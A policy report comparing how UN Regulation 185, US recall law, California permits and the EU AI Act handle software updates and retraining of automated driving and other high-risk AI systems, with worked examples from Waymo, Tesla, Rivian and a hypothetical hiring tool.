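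Some cases are simple. Fixing the music player does not change the safety case. Extending a motorway system to city driving adds claims that the authority has never examined, so the maker would surely need the authority's agreement first.

The difficult updates are the kind that robotaxi companies release most often. Suppose Waymo had held a UN approval in August 2025, when it changed how its cars predict the behaviour of other road users. The cars would have operated in the same places under the same claims, and probably no figure on the approval form would have changed. But the tests supporting those claims would have used the old software.

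The rules on such an update have two defensible readings. One is that the approval is unaffected, because the authority approved the claims and the process for supporting them, and the maker has used that process to renew the evidence. The other relies on Regulation 156, under which makers must consider whether the old test results still cover the car. On that reading, every retrained model may affect the approval, and the maker must go to the authority before each release.

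The drafters have left the point open, listing "system updates and thresholds" in May 2026 among the topics for later work on putting the rules into practice. The draft had included a paragraph on validating software updates. Britain proposed deleting it in November 2025, saying it should have been removed when the group approved new provisions on cyber security and software updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025). This suggests that the drafters wanted updates to go mainly through the general software rules, which were not written with safety cases in mind.

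The guidance is unlikely to settle the matter either. Its latest version, dated 13 November 2026, covers approval procedures, safety management, the safety case and monitoring. The World Forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). But the drafters meant it to explain the rules without adding obligations, so it cannot set a binding threshold where the regulation has none. The preparatory workshops proposed no change to the regulation's administrative provisions, the part of a UN regulation that normally deals with modifications and extensions.

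Until negotiators agree on a threshold, each authority will in practice set its own. A maker that finds one authority strict can apply to another, since treaty members recognise one another's approvals.

### Monitoring after release

Regulation 185 also requires makers to monitor their systems once they are on the road and report significant safety events to the authorities. Each vehicle must carry a data recorder for automated driving. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, regards this as the more important test. Its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, said in FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the rules should be seen as a beginning and evolve as evidence from the road accumulates.

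For updates, monitoring is the duty most likely to catch a regression that the maker's tests missed. How soon it does so depends on what makers must report. The draft guidance defines thresholds for "critical occurrences", and SAE proposed clarifying that a performance problem amounts to an unreasonable risk only after the maker has analysed how often it occurs and how severe it is. That filter is sensible for isolated problems, but a fault introduced by last week's update has had little time to recur, so the maker could reasonably but wrongly conclude that it was minor.

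On 2 October 2026 the European Commission put forward candidate amendments on safety management and monitoring, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Several bear directly on updates:

- explicit links from monitoring findings to corrective action and to a review of the approval
- an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet
- objective, measurable criteria for classifying occurrences
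- "leading" safety indicators, which record near misses and risky behaviour before anyone is hurt

The first would matter most. Without it, a maker might report a series of dangerous incidents while its approval remained unchanged, and the authority would have to decide whether the reports cast doubt on the safety case. The recovery plan might also help with faulty updates that install correctly, which the recovery rule in Regulation 156 does not cover.

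The Commission also wants to harmonise safety management audits and the mutual recognition of the resulting certificates. Carmakers and governments are already arguing over the same issue for software management. None of these amendments has been adopted, and some would clearly expand manufacturers' duties.

The case for leading indicators is that crashes are rare, so near misses give an earlier signal that a new version is worse. A Commission paper tested the idea on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American dataset of ordinary people's driving. It measured how well individual quantities separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832. These are good results for such simple measures, but they come from human drivers. An automated system may follow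 closely without danger because it reacts faster, or crash in ways that following distance does not predict.

In papers for the October session, Britain pointed to more basic faults in the text. It argued that the definition of a critical occurrence is logically inconsistent, and noted that some requirements have no matching assessment provision and vice versa. It also noted that the rules do not provide for switching a system back on after a fault has been cleared. If a maker disables its system across a fleet and then sends out an update to correct the fault, it is unclear what has to happen before the cars may drive themselves again.

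### A smaller burden or a larger one

A safety case could reduce the number of approvals a maker needs. The authority could approve a claim together with a method for proving it, and the maker could then renew the evidence for each release without seeking approval again. Under a test-based rule, the maker must return to the authority whenever a tested figure changes, even if the change is harmless.

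In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed going further, with an audited AI management system covering training data, model development, validation, change control and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the stated advantages include avoiding both test procedures specific to AI products and the re-approval of model updates. The proposal applies the logic of Regulation 156 to the driving model itself and has the same weakness, because the audit covers procedures and not individual models. It would be much more convincing if authorities also tested a sample of releases themselves.

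Another way to reduce the number of approvals would be to let the company that builds an automated driving system get approval for the system alone, as makers of lamps and tyres do for their products. Britain and its approval authority have considered this. One assessment could then serve several vehicle types, and presumably one extension could cover an update to all of them. The British paper acknowledges that the requirements would be hard to split between supplier and carmaker, that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

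The burden could also grow a great deal. If authorities treat the safety case as an approved document, any change to its evidence changes what they approved. Tesla's supervised software is driver assistance and so falls outside Regulation 185, but its three releases between mid-April and mid-June 2026 give an idea of the pace of updates. An authority that took three months over each extension would still be examining the first when the third was ready. Makers would respond by bundling changes into fewer releases, which would delay fixes and make it harder to find which change had caused a new fault.

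End-to-end systems, in which a single model does the whole driving task, make this worse. Retraining the model may change any part of it, so nearly all the evidence may need renewing. Japan has proposed that negotiators identify the issues these systems raise, discuss whether the systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. That order seems right, but it will take time, and more of these systems will be on the road before the rules change.

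Regulation 185 was written to cover a system's whole life, so a duty to keep the safety case up to date is not scope creep. A duty to obtain an extension for each retraining would be closer to it, because the drafters knew that updates needed a threshold but postponed choosing one. The most workable threshold would probably depend on whether an update changes the claims, the driving conditions or the method of producing evidence. Routine retraining would then not need an extension. Waymo's August 2025 release would not have needed one either, so the manufacturer's own tests and early monitoring would have to catch faults like the one in that release.

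The group that will take up these questions will first meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, with approvals, the safety case and in-service monitoring on the agenda, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

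## How United States recall law treats over-the-air fixes

Under the UN rules, a carmaker planning an update must check whether the change could affect an approval. The United States has no such approvals, so a carmaker can send new driving software to every car it has sold without asking permission. Recall duties arise only if the old software was unsafe or violated a federal standard. In that case, the carmaker must conduct a recall even if the update has already fixed the problem.

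### No federal approval before release

NHTSA does not test or license vehicle software before release. The Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the basis of both the federal standards and the recall system, forbids manufacturers from knowingly disabling equipment that a standard requires, so an update that switched off the brake warning light would be illegal. But each manufacturer decides for itself whether its update disables required equipment.

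Few of the standards address how software drives. In *2026 SAE Conference Keynote*, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison (2026), said that the country has no standard for the competence of automated driving systems, so a vehicle that meets the existing standards may go on public roads. Many of those standards assume a human driver, and some define brake tests by the force on a pedal. Changing a standard takes seven years on average, and a company that releases software monthly would issue more than eighty releases in that time.

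NHTSA has long doubted whether it could write a standard for driving competence. The Safety Act requires standards to be objective and practicable, with tests that others can repeat, but a car may meet endless situations. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), the agency sought comments on the problem and acknowledged that its earlier notices had focused more on vehicle design than on the performance of the driving system. Morrison thinks the technology and engineers' understanding of it have advanced since then. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the administration was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. Until those exist, recalls are the main federal means of dealing with bad driving software.

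### The recall duty, step by step

A manufacturer must recall vehicles that violate a federal standard or have a safety defect. Measurement can usually show a violation, but identifying a safety defect takes judgment because the defect must pose an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a defect exists when a significant number of failures occur in normal use. That number does not have to be large, and no one has to have been hurt.

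Congress wrote the recall law with mechanical parts in mind. In 2016 NHTSA issued guidance that treats software, including updates sent after sale, as vehicle equipment under that law. This widened the duty to recall only slightly, because Congress had tied it to the safety risk rather than the kind of part.

The maker normally decides whether a defect exists. NHTSA can investigate and eventually order a recall, though makers usually agree to one first. Once a maker decides that a defect exists, it has five working days to file a defect report describing the fault, the vehicles affected and the planned remedy. A maker could in theory delay the report by delaying the decision, so NHTSA holds that the five days can also start when the maker should have recognised the defect.

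The maker must then write to owners by first-class mail within 60 days of the report, explaining the fault and how to get it remedied. If it has no remedy yet, it sends an interim letter and a second one later. The remedy is free, and the maker must have a plan for reimbursing owners who paid for a repair before they heard of the recall.

The last duty is to report progress. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, a Federal Register notice from November 2025, lists at least eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. Larger makers must also let the public look up a vehicle by its identification number and update each recalled vehicle's status at least weekly for 15 years. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation monitors the letters and the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*.

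The Rivian recall of 2025, over the highway assistance system that had misread the traffic ahead, shows how these deadlines fit together.

| Step | Federal deadline | Rivian |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the fix | No waiting period | 3 June |
| Deciding that there is a safety defect | No fixed date | 29 August |
| Report to NHTSA | Five working days after the decision | 8 September, the fifth working day |
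| Letters to owners | 60 days after the report | Planned for 4 November, day 57 |
| Progress reports | Eight quarterly, then three annual | Until about 2030 |

Rivian met both numerical deadlines, yet it had sent the fix 87 days before it decided that there was a defect. The recall rules don't prevent this, because they set deadlines for the paperwork but no earliest date for a repair. Tesla did something similar in 2024, when it used an over-the-air update to correct a fault in the tyre-pressure monitors of about 700,000 cars before the formal recall notice came out, according to the Chinese motoring news service 网通社 (2026).

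### The Autopilot letter of October 2021

In 2021 NHTSA and Tesla clashed over whether a maker that has already repaired its cars still has anything to report. That August the agency opened an investigation into Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, after a series of collisions with parked emergency vehicles. Teslas had struck such vehicles 12 times in all. In late September Tesla sent out software that better recognised parked emergency vehicles, but it did not file a recall.

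In October 2021 NHTSA wrote to Tesla's director of field quality to ask why the company had not issued a recall. *Safety officials want to know why Tesla didn't issue a recall* (Morris, 2021) quotes the agency's position that "any manufacturer issuing an over-the-air update that mitigates a defect" must file a recall notice in good time if the defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

NHTSA's rule applies only when there is a defect, and Tesla could have accepted the rule while denying that its cars had one. NHTSA had not finished its investigation, so it had not officially found a defect. Autopilot leaves the driver responsible, and an attentive driver should see a parked fire engine. On that view, the September update improved a product that was already lawful.

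It is hard to call a software update routine when the maker is under investigation for the pattern of crashes the update targets. If Tesla could replace the software without filing a report, NHTSA would also be investigating a version no longer on the road, with no official description of what had changed or whether the change worked.

The letter established that the regulator would treat a wireless fix like any other repair, but it did not settle how to tell a defect from a shortcoming. In December 2023, the Autopilot investigation led to a recall of about two million Teslas, which the company again remedied with a software update.

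### The argument over the word "recall"

Tesla and its supporters have also objected to the term "recall". In 2022 Tesla recalled more than a million cars over a window fault that it fixed with an update. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, called the terminology "outdated & inaccurate" and said he knew of no injuries. In *Tesla fans call for recall terminology update*, Teslarati, a news site that follows Tesla closely, complains that headlines about millions of recalled cars often refer to updates that cars download while their owners sleep.

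The critics' favourite example is the recall of 2.2 million Teslas whose brake, parking and antilock warning lights had letters smaller than 3.2 millimetres, the minimum in two federal standards. A wireless update enlarged the letters. NHTSA's letters to owners went out about two months later. Sawyer Merritt, a Tesla shareholder, then started a petition asking the agency to stop classifying wireless updates as recalls and to end paper notices, according to Teslarati's *This petition urges the NHTSA to stop calling OTA updates ‘recalls’*.

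NHTSA replied that the method of repair "makes no difference to the safety risk posed by a defect". It also said that telling owners about a fix that installs itself is useful because the download may fail or the new software may not cure the fault. An owner who knows about the fault can check for the update and recognise the problem if it comes back.

Critics are right that the word "recall" covers faults of very different severity, but this has little to do with software. A manufacturer that must reprint a misleading door-frame label also conducts a recall, and the word sounds just as alarming there. Federal law already lets a manufacturer petition NHTSA to declare a trivial breach of a standard inconsequential to safety. If the petition succeeds, the manufacturer doesn't have to notify owners or provide a remedy. Wireless repairs are so cheap that a petition may not be worth the trouble,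 which probably means more recalls for minor faults.

A separate name for wireless fixes would also sort recalls by how the fix is delivered, when grading them by danger would serve owners better. The Autopilot recall and the enlarged letters would go in one category because both arrived by software, and a failing steering joint and a misprinted label would go in the other. NHTSA's public dataset of recalls goes back to 1966, and leaving out the wireless ones would remove most of what outsiders can learn about faults in driving software.

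This issue no longer concerns only Tesla. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Recalls Report* (2026) lists Ford, Honda, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo among the makers that remedied recalls wholly or partly over the air between 2021 and 2025.

### What the paperwork costs

The complaint about letters is easier to test, because NHTSA has to estimate the burden of its forms before the White House budget office will renew them. In its November 2025 notice, NHTSA estimated that the recall paperwork takes 68,879 hours and costs about $85.6 million a year. The estimate covers roughly 240 manufacturers filing an average of 976 recall reports.

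Nearly all of the money goes on sending letters to owners. NHTSA estimated that makers send 51.4 million letters a year at $1.53 each, including the cost of buying owners' addresses from the states. Interim letters bring this to $81 million, about 95 per cent of the total. Labour accounts for only $4.4 million. Some of the hours in the notice are plainly wrong. For example, it lists the work on interim letters as both 1,250 and 340 hours, but errors of that size hardly affect the total.

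By NHTSA's estimates, a recall takes a large carmaker a little over 100 hours of work, worth less than $7,000 at the labour rates in the notice. That includes 40 hours for the defect report, 40 for dealer notification and 11 for drafting the owners' letter, plus progress reports and a few smaller tasks. NHTSA estimated that weekly status updates could add up to an hour a week for each recall. That would come to 780 hours over 15 years, though a carmaker that automates the updates should need far less.

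An over-the-air fix avoids almost none of these requirements. The maker saves on parts and workshop time, possibly a great deal, but the notice does not include those costs. The maker still files the report, mails the letters, and submits progress reports, even if nearly every vehicle was fixed before the campaign began. Of the paperwork, it probably avoids only the interim letters, which are unnecessary when a fix is ready.

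At NHTSA's average price, Rivian's letters would cost about $37,000. By the time Rivian filed its report, more than 99 per cent of the cars had the new software, so at most 242 owners still needed it, and the mailing would cost about $150 for each of them. The 2.2 million letters telling Tesla owners about the size of their warning lights would have cost around $3.4 million. These mailings are wasteful, but they cost little compared with the cars and don't delay anything.

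Changing how makers notify owners of recalls is difficult because federal law prescribes first-class mail. In January 2025, NHTSA (2025) proposed requiring electronic notice in addition to the letters, as two Acts of Congress had directed. This would help owners who ignore their mail, but it wouldn't address objections to sending 51 million letters.

### When is an improvement a remedy?

All these duties depend on there being a defect, and defects are hard to define in driving software. A brake hose should not leak, so a leaking hose is defective. But no one has specified how often a driver-assistance system may misjudge a stopped car, and every version will sometimes do so. An update that halves those errors improves safety, but it does not prove that the earlier version was unlawful.

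Whether old software counts as defective depends largely on what it is compared with. Comparing it with the new version would turn every safety improvement into a recall and give the companies that improve fastest the worst records. If it is compared with the version before it, a regression such as Waymo's school-bus fault counts as a defect, but a weakness present since the first release never does. The UN's new rule for automated driving compares the system with a competent and careful human driver. This seems the best of the three standards for driverless cars, but it suits driver assistance less well because the human is supposed to be part of the system.

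NHTSA has not published a threshold of this kind. Company reports suggest that it can be low. Rivian conducted a recall after one minor collision, and Waymo conducted one over the school buses after traffic citations alone. But the public record contains only the cases that makers reported by choice or under pressure from NHTSA, so it can't be used to count similar corrections that went out as ordinary updates.

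There are good reasons to expect that makers release some safety fixes without filing a recall. A recall brings bad press, questions from the regulator, and a document that injured people's lawyers can use. These matter much more to the maker than the paperwork, which costs an average of about $88,000 per report across the industry. If the maker instead describes the same correction as "improved handling of stopped vehicles", it avoids most of these consequences. This is easier to do when an update bundles many changes together. A retrained model may correct one dangerous behavior along with a hundred changes that don't affect safety, and an engineer might honestly describe the whole release as an improvement.

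Delay is a subtler danger. A maker may send the fix at once but delay declaring the old software defective, as Rivian did. This does drivers little harm, though outsiders learn of the fault late. It would be much worse if a maker delayed the fix itself because releasing it could look like an admission. The 2021 letter may have slightly strengthened that temptation, since a maker might have to explain a corrective update but could avoid this by changing nothing. But every further crash with the old software adds to the maker's legal exposure, and few companies seem likely to accept that knowingly to avoid filing a form.

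NHTSA has some means of catching a mislabelled fix. Makers must send it their communications to owners and dealers about any software update that addresses a defect, whether or not the defect concerns safety, a spokesperson told Teslarati. The agency also collects reports of crashes involving automated vehicles and some driver-assistance systems, so it can notice a pattern without relying on release notes. It can also punish late or missing recalls. In November 2024, Ford agreed to a consent order with a $165 million civil penalty over its handling of defective rear-view cameras, AutoInformed reports. The penalty is nearly twice what NHTSA estimates the whole industry spends on recall paperwork each year.

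A penalty on that scale should deter a maker from sitting on a known hardware fault. It is less likely to deter a maker from reclassifying a software fix when the maker can say in good faith that it saw no defect, and the cars no longer run the old version that might provide evidence of one. A federal requirement to file a record of every change to driving software, without any admission of fault, would give makers less reason to reclassify fixes. Because the requirement would also cover thousands of harmless updates, each record would need to be very short.

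### The recall summit of November 2026

In early November 2026 NHTSA held a conference, RecallsNext, on the future of the recall system. Wireless updates were one of the main subjects, according to 网通社. Morrison told the meeting that NHTSA had overseen nearly 900 recalls in 2025, affecting more than 29 million vehicles. He said that about four in ten owners gave inconvenience as the main reason for leaving a recall repair undone, and that over-the-air fixes usually reach a high proportion of cars.

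NHTSA supervises wireless fixes in the same way as workshop recalls, but it is exploring more flexibility in how makers notify owners. That is the right focus, since notification accounts for much of the cost. The agency may not be able to go far alone, because the statute requires first-class mail. It could perhaps shorten what the letter must contain or let one letter cover several completed fixes, but ending paper notices would take Congress.

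Much of NHTSA's other recall work has concerned workshop repairs. *NHTSA funding could help truck owners catch safety recalls sooner* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the agency is offering states $1.5 million to improve recall notices by including them in registration renewal reminders. According to Morrison, notices from state motor vehicle departments can produce two to three times the repair rate of the maker's own letters. The agency also launched a tool that lets dealers and fleet operators check up to 100 vehicles at a time. Its earlier report to Congress, *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), examined how to get owners to notice, understand and act on recall letters. An update that installs itself overnight removes most of that problem, so the two kinds of recall need different letters. A letter about a car that needs a part has to get the owner to a garage,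 while a letter about a wireless fix has to explain how to confirm that the software arrived and what to watch for if it did not work.

The conference also discussed how wireless recalls should apply to automated vehicles. The present rules fit robotaxi fleets poorly because one company often builds the driving system, owns the cars and installs the update, so it would send the owner's letter to itself. Passengers and other road users get no letter. For such fleets, nearly all the benefit comes from the public report to NHTSA, so it would be easy to argue for dropping the owner's letter but harder to argue for dropping the report. NHTSA took public comments until 5 December 2026 and has not yet proposed any change.

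### State permits, chiefly California's

States impose the only real prior approval that American companies face for automated driving, and it covers where and how the cars operate more than their code. Federal law bars states from setting their own vehicle safety standard where a federal one covers the same aspect of performance, so they generally do not regulate safety design, but they do license drivers and control the use of their roads. In 2025, for example, Texas passed a law requiring companies to get state authorisation before running driverless vehicles commercially.

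California has the most developed system. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, meaning use by the public. Under the deployment rules that took effect in 2018, a company must describe its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it designed the car to drive itself. It must also certify that the car cannot drive itself outside that domain. To extend the domain, for instance to freeways, higher speeds or fog, or to change the level of automation, the company must apply to amend its permit and wait for the department's approval. The department began revising these rules in 2025, partly to allow heavy lorries.

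A company that carries passengers also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates limousines and ride-hailing companies. The commission approves a passenger safety plan, and the company must file a new version for approval if it changes its operations in a way that materially affects the plan. Waymo applied in January 2024 to extend its paid service to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula and received approval on 1 March.

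Neither agency has to approve a new version of the driving software that stays within the approved conditions. Waymo could have sent its August 2025 release, the source of the school-bus fault, to California cars without amending a permit, because the roads and speeds would have stayed the same. The 2018 rules also require a maker to certify that it will provide updates at least once a year, so that its cars keep up with changes in traffic law. California thus has the kind of threshold that UN negotiators have postponed choosing, and retraining the software does not by itself require approval.

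A permit also gives the regulator power to stop a service. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, on 24 October 2023, three weeks after one of its cars struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles and corrected their software over the air. The federal recall closed once the cars had the update, but the state permits stayed suspended, and Cruise could not resume driverless service in California merely by showing that it had installed a fix.

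None of this applies to Tesla's supervised software, because California treats driver assistance as ordinary human driving. The state's leverage over automated vehicles could also shrink. Morrison said the federal framework now in preparation would bring the country closer to a single national standard, and such a standard might displace some state conditions.

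## When an update makes an AI system new under the EU AI Act

California lets a robotaxi company retrain its driving software without a new permit, as long as the cars keep to their approved roads and conditions. Under the EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in 2024, retraining alone can turn a system into a new product that needs a new assessment. The rule applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or predicts complications after surgery. It covers any "substantial modification", meaning a change that the company did not plan for in its first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its purpose. The rule takes effect in December 2027 at the earliest, so it has not yet been applied to real updates.

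### Why cars fall outside the rule

The rule does not bind carmakers directly. An annex to the Act lists existing EU product laws in two parts. Section A covers products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. If AI in one of these products counts as high-risk, the maker must meet both the Act's requirements and the existing product rules. Section B covers cars, trains, aircraft and several other products. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in Section B products from nearly all of the Act, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The excluded articles include the one that requires a new assessment after a substantial modification and the one on companies that modify somebody else's system. AI that steers a car can therefore be legally high-risk without its maker owing any of the Act's high-risk duties.

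The exclusion depends on the product, not the setting. Software that manages a city's traffic signals can fall fully under the Act, even though the software driving cars through the junction does not. Amendments in 2026 added the EU's new Machinery Regulation to Section B, which reduced the Act's direct reach over machinery.

The Act can still affect cars indirectly. Articles 107 and 109 amended the EU's main laws on vehicle approval and vehicle safety. When the Commission writes certain detailed rules under those laws for AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, though it does not have to copy them. These requirements include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

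Articles 107 and 109 carry only the requirements into vehicle law. The provisions on substantial modification are in other parts of the Act, so the Commission could comply fully with both articles without bringing the new-product rule into vehicle law. Vehicle law would keep its own trigger, the extension of an approval, but new requirements could make that trigger easier to reach. For instance, if the Commission required carmakers to document their training data for approval, retraining might change an approved document and so need an extension.

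The duty in Articles 107 and 109 has applied only since 27 July 2026, and it is unclear whether the Commission has adopted any vehicle rules under it. The EU's rules for approving automated driving systems date from 2022, two years before the AI Act.

### The two triggers and the new assessment

Outside vehicles, the Act classes two kinds of AI system as high-risk. One is AI that is a safety component of a Section A product, or is itself such a product, if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The other is AI intended for uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including employment, education and law enforcement.

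Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider (the company that supplies it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into use that the provider did not foresee or plan in that first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

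An AI system's intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, and the provider's sales materials help define it. A company could therefore change that purpose by advertising the system for a new use, without changing the software.

Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system must undergo a new conformity assessment, even if only existing users will keep using it. The requirement therefore covers updates to products already sold. According to CERRE, the modified system counts as a new one under Recital 128, in the Act's preamble.

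The burden of a new assessment depends on who carries it out. In seven of the eight Annex III areas, including employment, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. A vendor of hiring software must therefore finish its assessment before release, but it does not need anyone's approval. For biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, a notified body must do the assessment unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards or specifications. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated. Medical devices and other Section A products follow the procedure in their own product law.

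Providers that assess their own systems can still be fined for breaching their duties, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the other Annex III areas if self-assessment proves ineffective.

Under Article 25, a customer or reseller that makes a substantial modification to a system becomes its provider, and the original provider stops being responsible for that system. The original provider must still help the new one, which under the 2026 amendments includes, where relevant, sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. A provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. CERRE notes that the customer does not appear to have a direct duty to tell the original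 provider about a modification. The original provider might therefore send a routine update without knowing that it is no longer legally responsible for the system.

### What the Blue Guide leaves alone

The idea that a changed product can become a new one is older than the AI Act. The Commission's "Blue Guide", a handbook on EU product rules last revised in 2022, treats a modified product as new when three conditions hold:

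- the modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee
- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has risen
- somebody supplies the modified product or puts it into service

The AI Act's definition has no equivalent of the second condition. Compliance need only be "affected", and an update that makes a system more accurate arguably affects its compliance as much as one that makes it less accurate. Read literally, the definition would require new assessments for improvements. If the Blue Guide's condition also applies, an update that creates no new hazard and raises no risk is not substantial. This reading fits the Act's purpose better, since a law meant to reduce risk should not burden a change that only reduces it. In practice the difference may be small, because a retrained model rarely improves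 at everything and the provider has to test it to find out where it got worse.

When a modified product needs a new assessment, the Blue Guide does not require the maker to repeat tests or rewrite documents on aspects that the modification did not affect. If a vendor changes how a hiring tool displays its rankings to recruiters, it can keep its evidence about the training data. This saves less work after retraining, which can change a model's behaviour well beyond what the vendor meant to change. The vendor could keep its evidence on record-keeping and perhaps cybersecurity, but it would need new evidence on accuracy and bias, which is likely to cost the most.

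The guide has a parallel test for software and allows updates and repairs to count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. The guide is not binding, but the Machinery Regulation will make a similar definition law from January 2027.

### Changes the provider planned for

For high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined at the first conformity assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. Medical regulators use similar change plans.

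The definition of substantial modification excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in its assessment, whether or not the system learns by itself. This matters because the phrase "continue to learn", read narrowly, covers only software that adjusts itself in use, while most high-risk systems probably change when engineers retrain them and release a new version. From the definition, CERRE concludes that an ordinary vendor update that follows a change plan probably needs no new assessment.

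The Act does not specify how precise a plan must be, and a provider benefits from writing a broad one. Suppose a vendor's plan allows it to retrain its hiring tool as long as the tool judges at least 90 per cent of applications correctly. Four-fifths of applicants belong to one group and one-fifth to another, and the tool is initially 90 per cent accurate for both. After retraining, it is 92 per cent accurate for the larger group and 84 per cent for the smaller one. Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 84 = 90.4 per cent, so the new version complies with the plan even though its error rate for the smaller group has risen from 10 to 16 per cent.

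A plan with a minimum for each group would have caught this. But the vendor assesses its own hiring tool, so nobody outside the company has to read the plan before the vendor relies on it, though the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act can examine it later. Much of the protection against bad retraining therefore depends on a plan the vendor wrote before it knew what the retraining would do.

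### A hiring tool, changed five ways

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank applicants. The vendor assessed it for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later also uses it to evaluate staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them. Promotion is a separate use in Annex III, and the vendor never validated the system on the new data. The retailer would become the provider because it made the changes.

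CERRE also describes four smaller changes and leaves their status open. The answers below apply the Act's wording to them.

| Change | Who makes it | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks staff for promotion, with new data and video analysis | Retailer | Likely, if not assessed in advance |
| Ranks applicants for every job the retailer advertises | Retailer | Probably, though the Annex III use is the same |
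| Retrains on the latest twelve months of applications | Retailer | Doubtful without a plan that covers it |
| Changes scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | Retailer | Probably not, if the vendor assessed that range of settings |
| Replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version | Vendor | Probably, unless the vendor planned for it |

The Act's wording favours a new assessment when a recruitment tool that its vendor assessed for shop work is used for every job, even if the code and data stay the same. Although one can argue that the purpose is still recruitment, the Act's definition of intended purpose includes the specific context of use. A test on applicants for shop jobs is also poor evidence of how well the tool ranks accountants.

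Routine retraining is the least clear case. The new data are of the same kind as the old, and the personnel department would probably regard the work as maintenance. Yet CERRE notes that performance may shift slightly between demographic groups, and the high-risk requirements cover bias. Each retraining may change little, but a model trained only on the latest twelve months of applications will, after a year, share no training data with the version the vendor assessed. A retailer without a data scientist could become responsible for a full conformity assessment by running the vendor's retraining tool. The vendor can prevent this by including retraining in its own assessment, with limits that the tool enforces.

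Changing the settings could turn even more customers into providers. Lowering a cut-off changes who reaches the shortlist, so it can change the risk even though the software stays the same. But customers expect to use the controls they bought, and making them providers for doing so would be scope creep in the ordinary sense. Here too the vendor is better placed to act, by assessing the range of settings it allows and blocking the rest.

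The vendor is responsible for the new underlying model. CERRE assumes that the model significantly changes the tool's predictive accuracy, and accuracy is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. The vendor can therefore hardly treat the replacement as maintenance unless its first assessment covered the change.

A cautious vendor would release the new model in stages. Software companies often start by giving the new version to a random group of users and comparing the results. The Act exempts development work before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE points out that a trial inside a live service could count either as development of the new version or as deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment, the vendor may have to finish the new assessment before running the trial that would give it the best evidence. The Act's supervised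 route for real-world tests of high-risk systems requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. Requiring consent is reasonable when a vendor experiments on job applicants, but a vendor that wants to avoid the paperwork may skip the trial and release the new version to everyone after testing it in-house.

### An exempt update in a hospital

A change plan can also exempt an update that causes problems in other systems. CERRE gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that uses four linked systems from separate vendors. Recalibrating the system that scores surgical risk can disrupt the ward alarms, because the ward system uses the score to set tighter alarm limits for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, so that staff do not face constant false alarms. A third system advises on anaesthetic doses, with more caution for high-risk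 patients, and a fourth uses the ward system's predictions to help allocate beds.

The recalibration makes the score more accurate for elderly people and follows a plan that the vendor declared in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the same score now means something different. If some elderly patients move from the high-risk class to a lower one, the new class may be right, but the ward system's vendor validated the looser alarm limits for that class on the patients the old version put there. An alarm could now come later for a patient who would previously have had tight limits, and that delay would affect decisions about intensive-care beds.

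The definition of substantial modification applies to one system at a time, so it does not cover this case, in which the risk of the combination has changed although no vendor has substantially modified its own product. The Act's other safeguards apply after release. Vendors must monitor their systems in use, and the hospital must monitor them according to the vendors' instructions. If the hospital has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, the hospital must stop using the system and inform the vendor and the authority.

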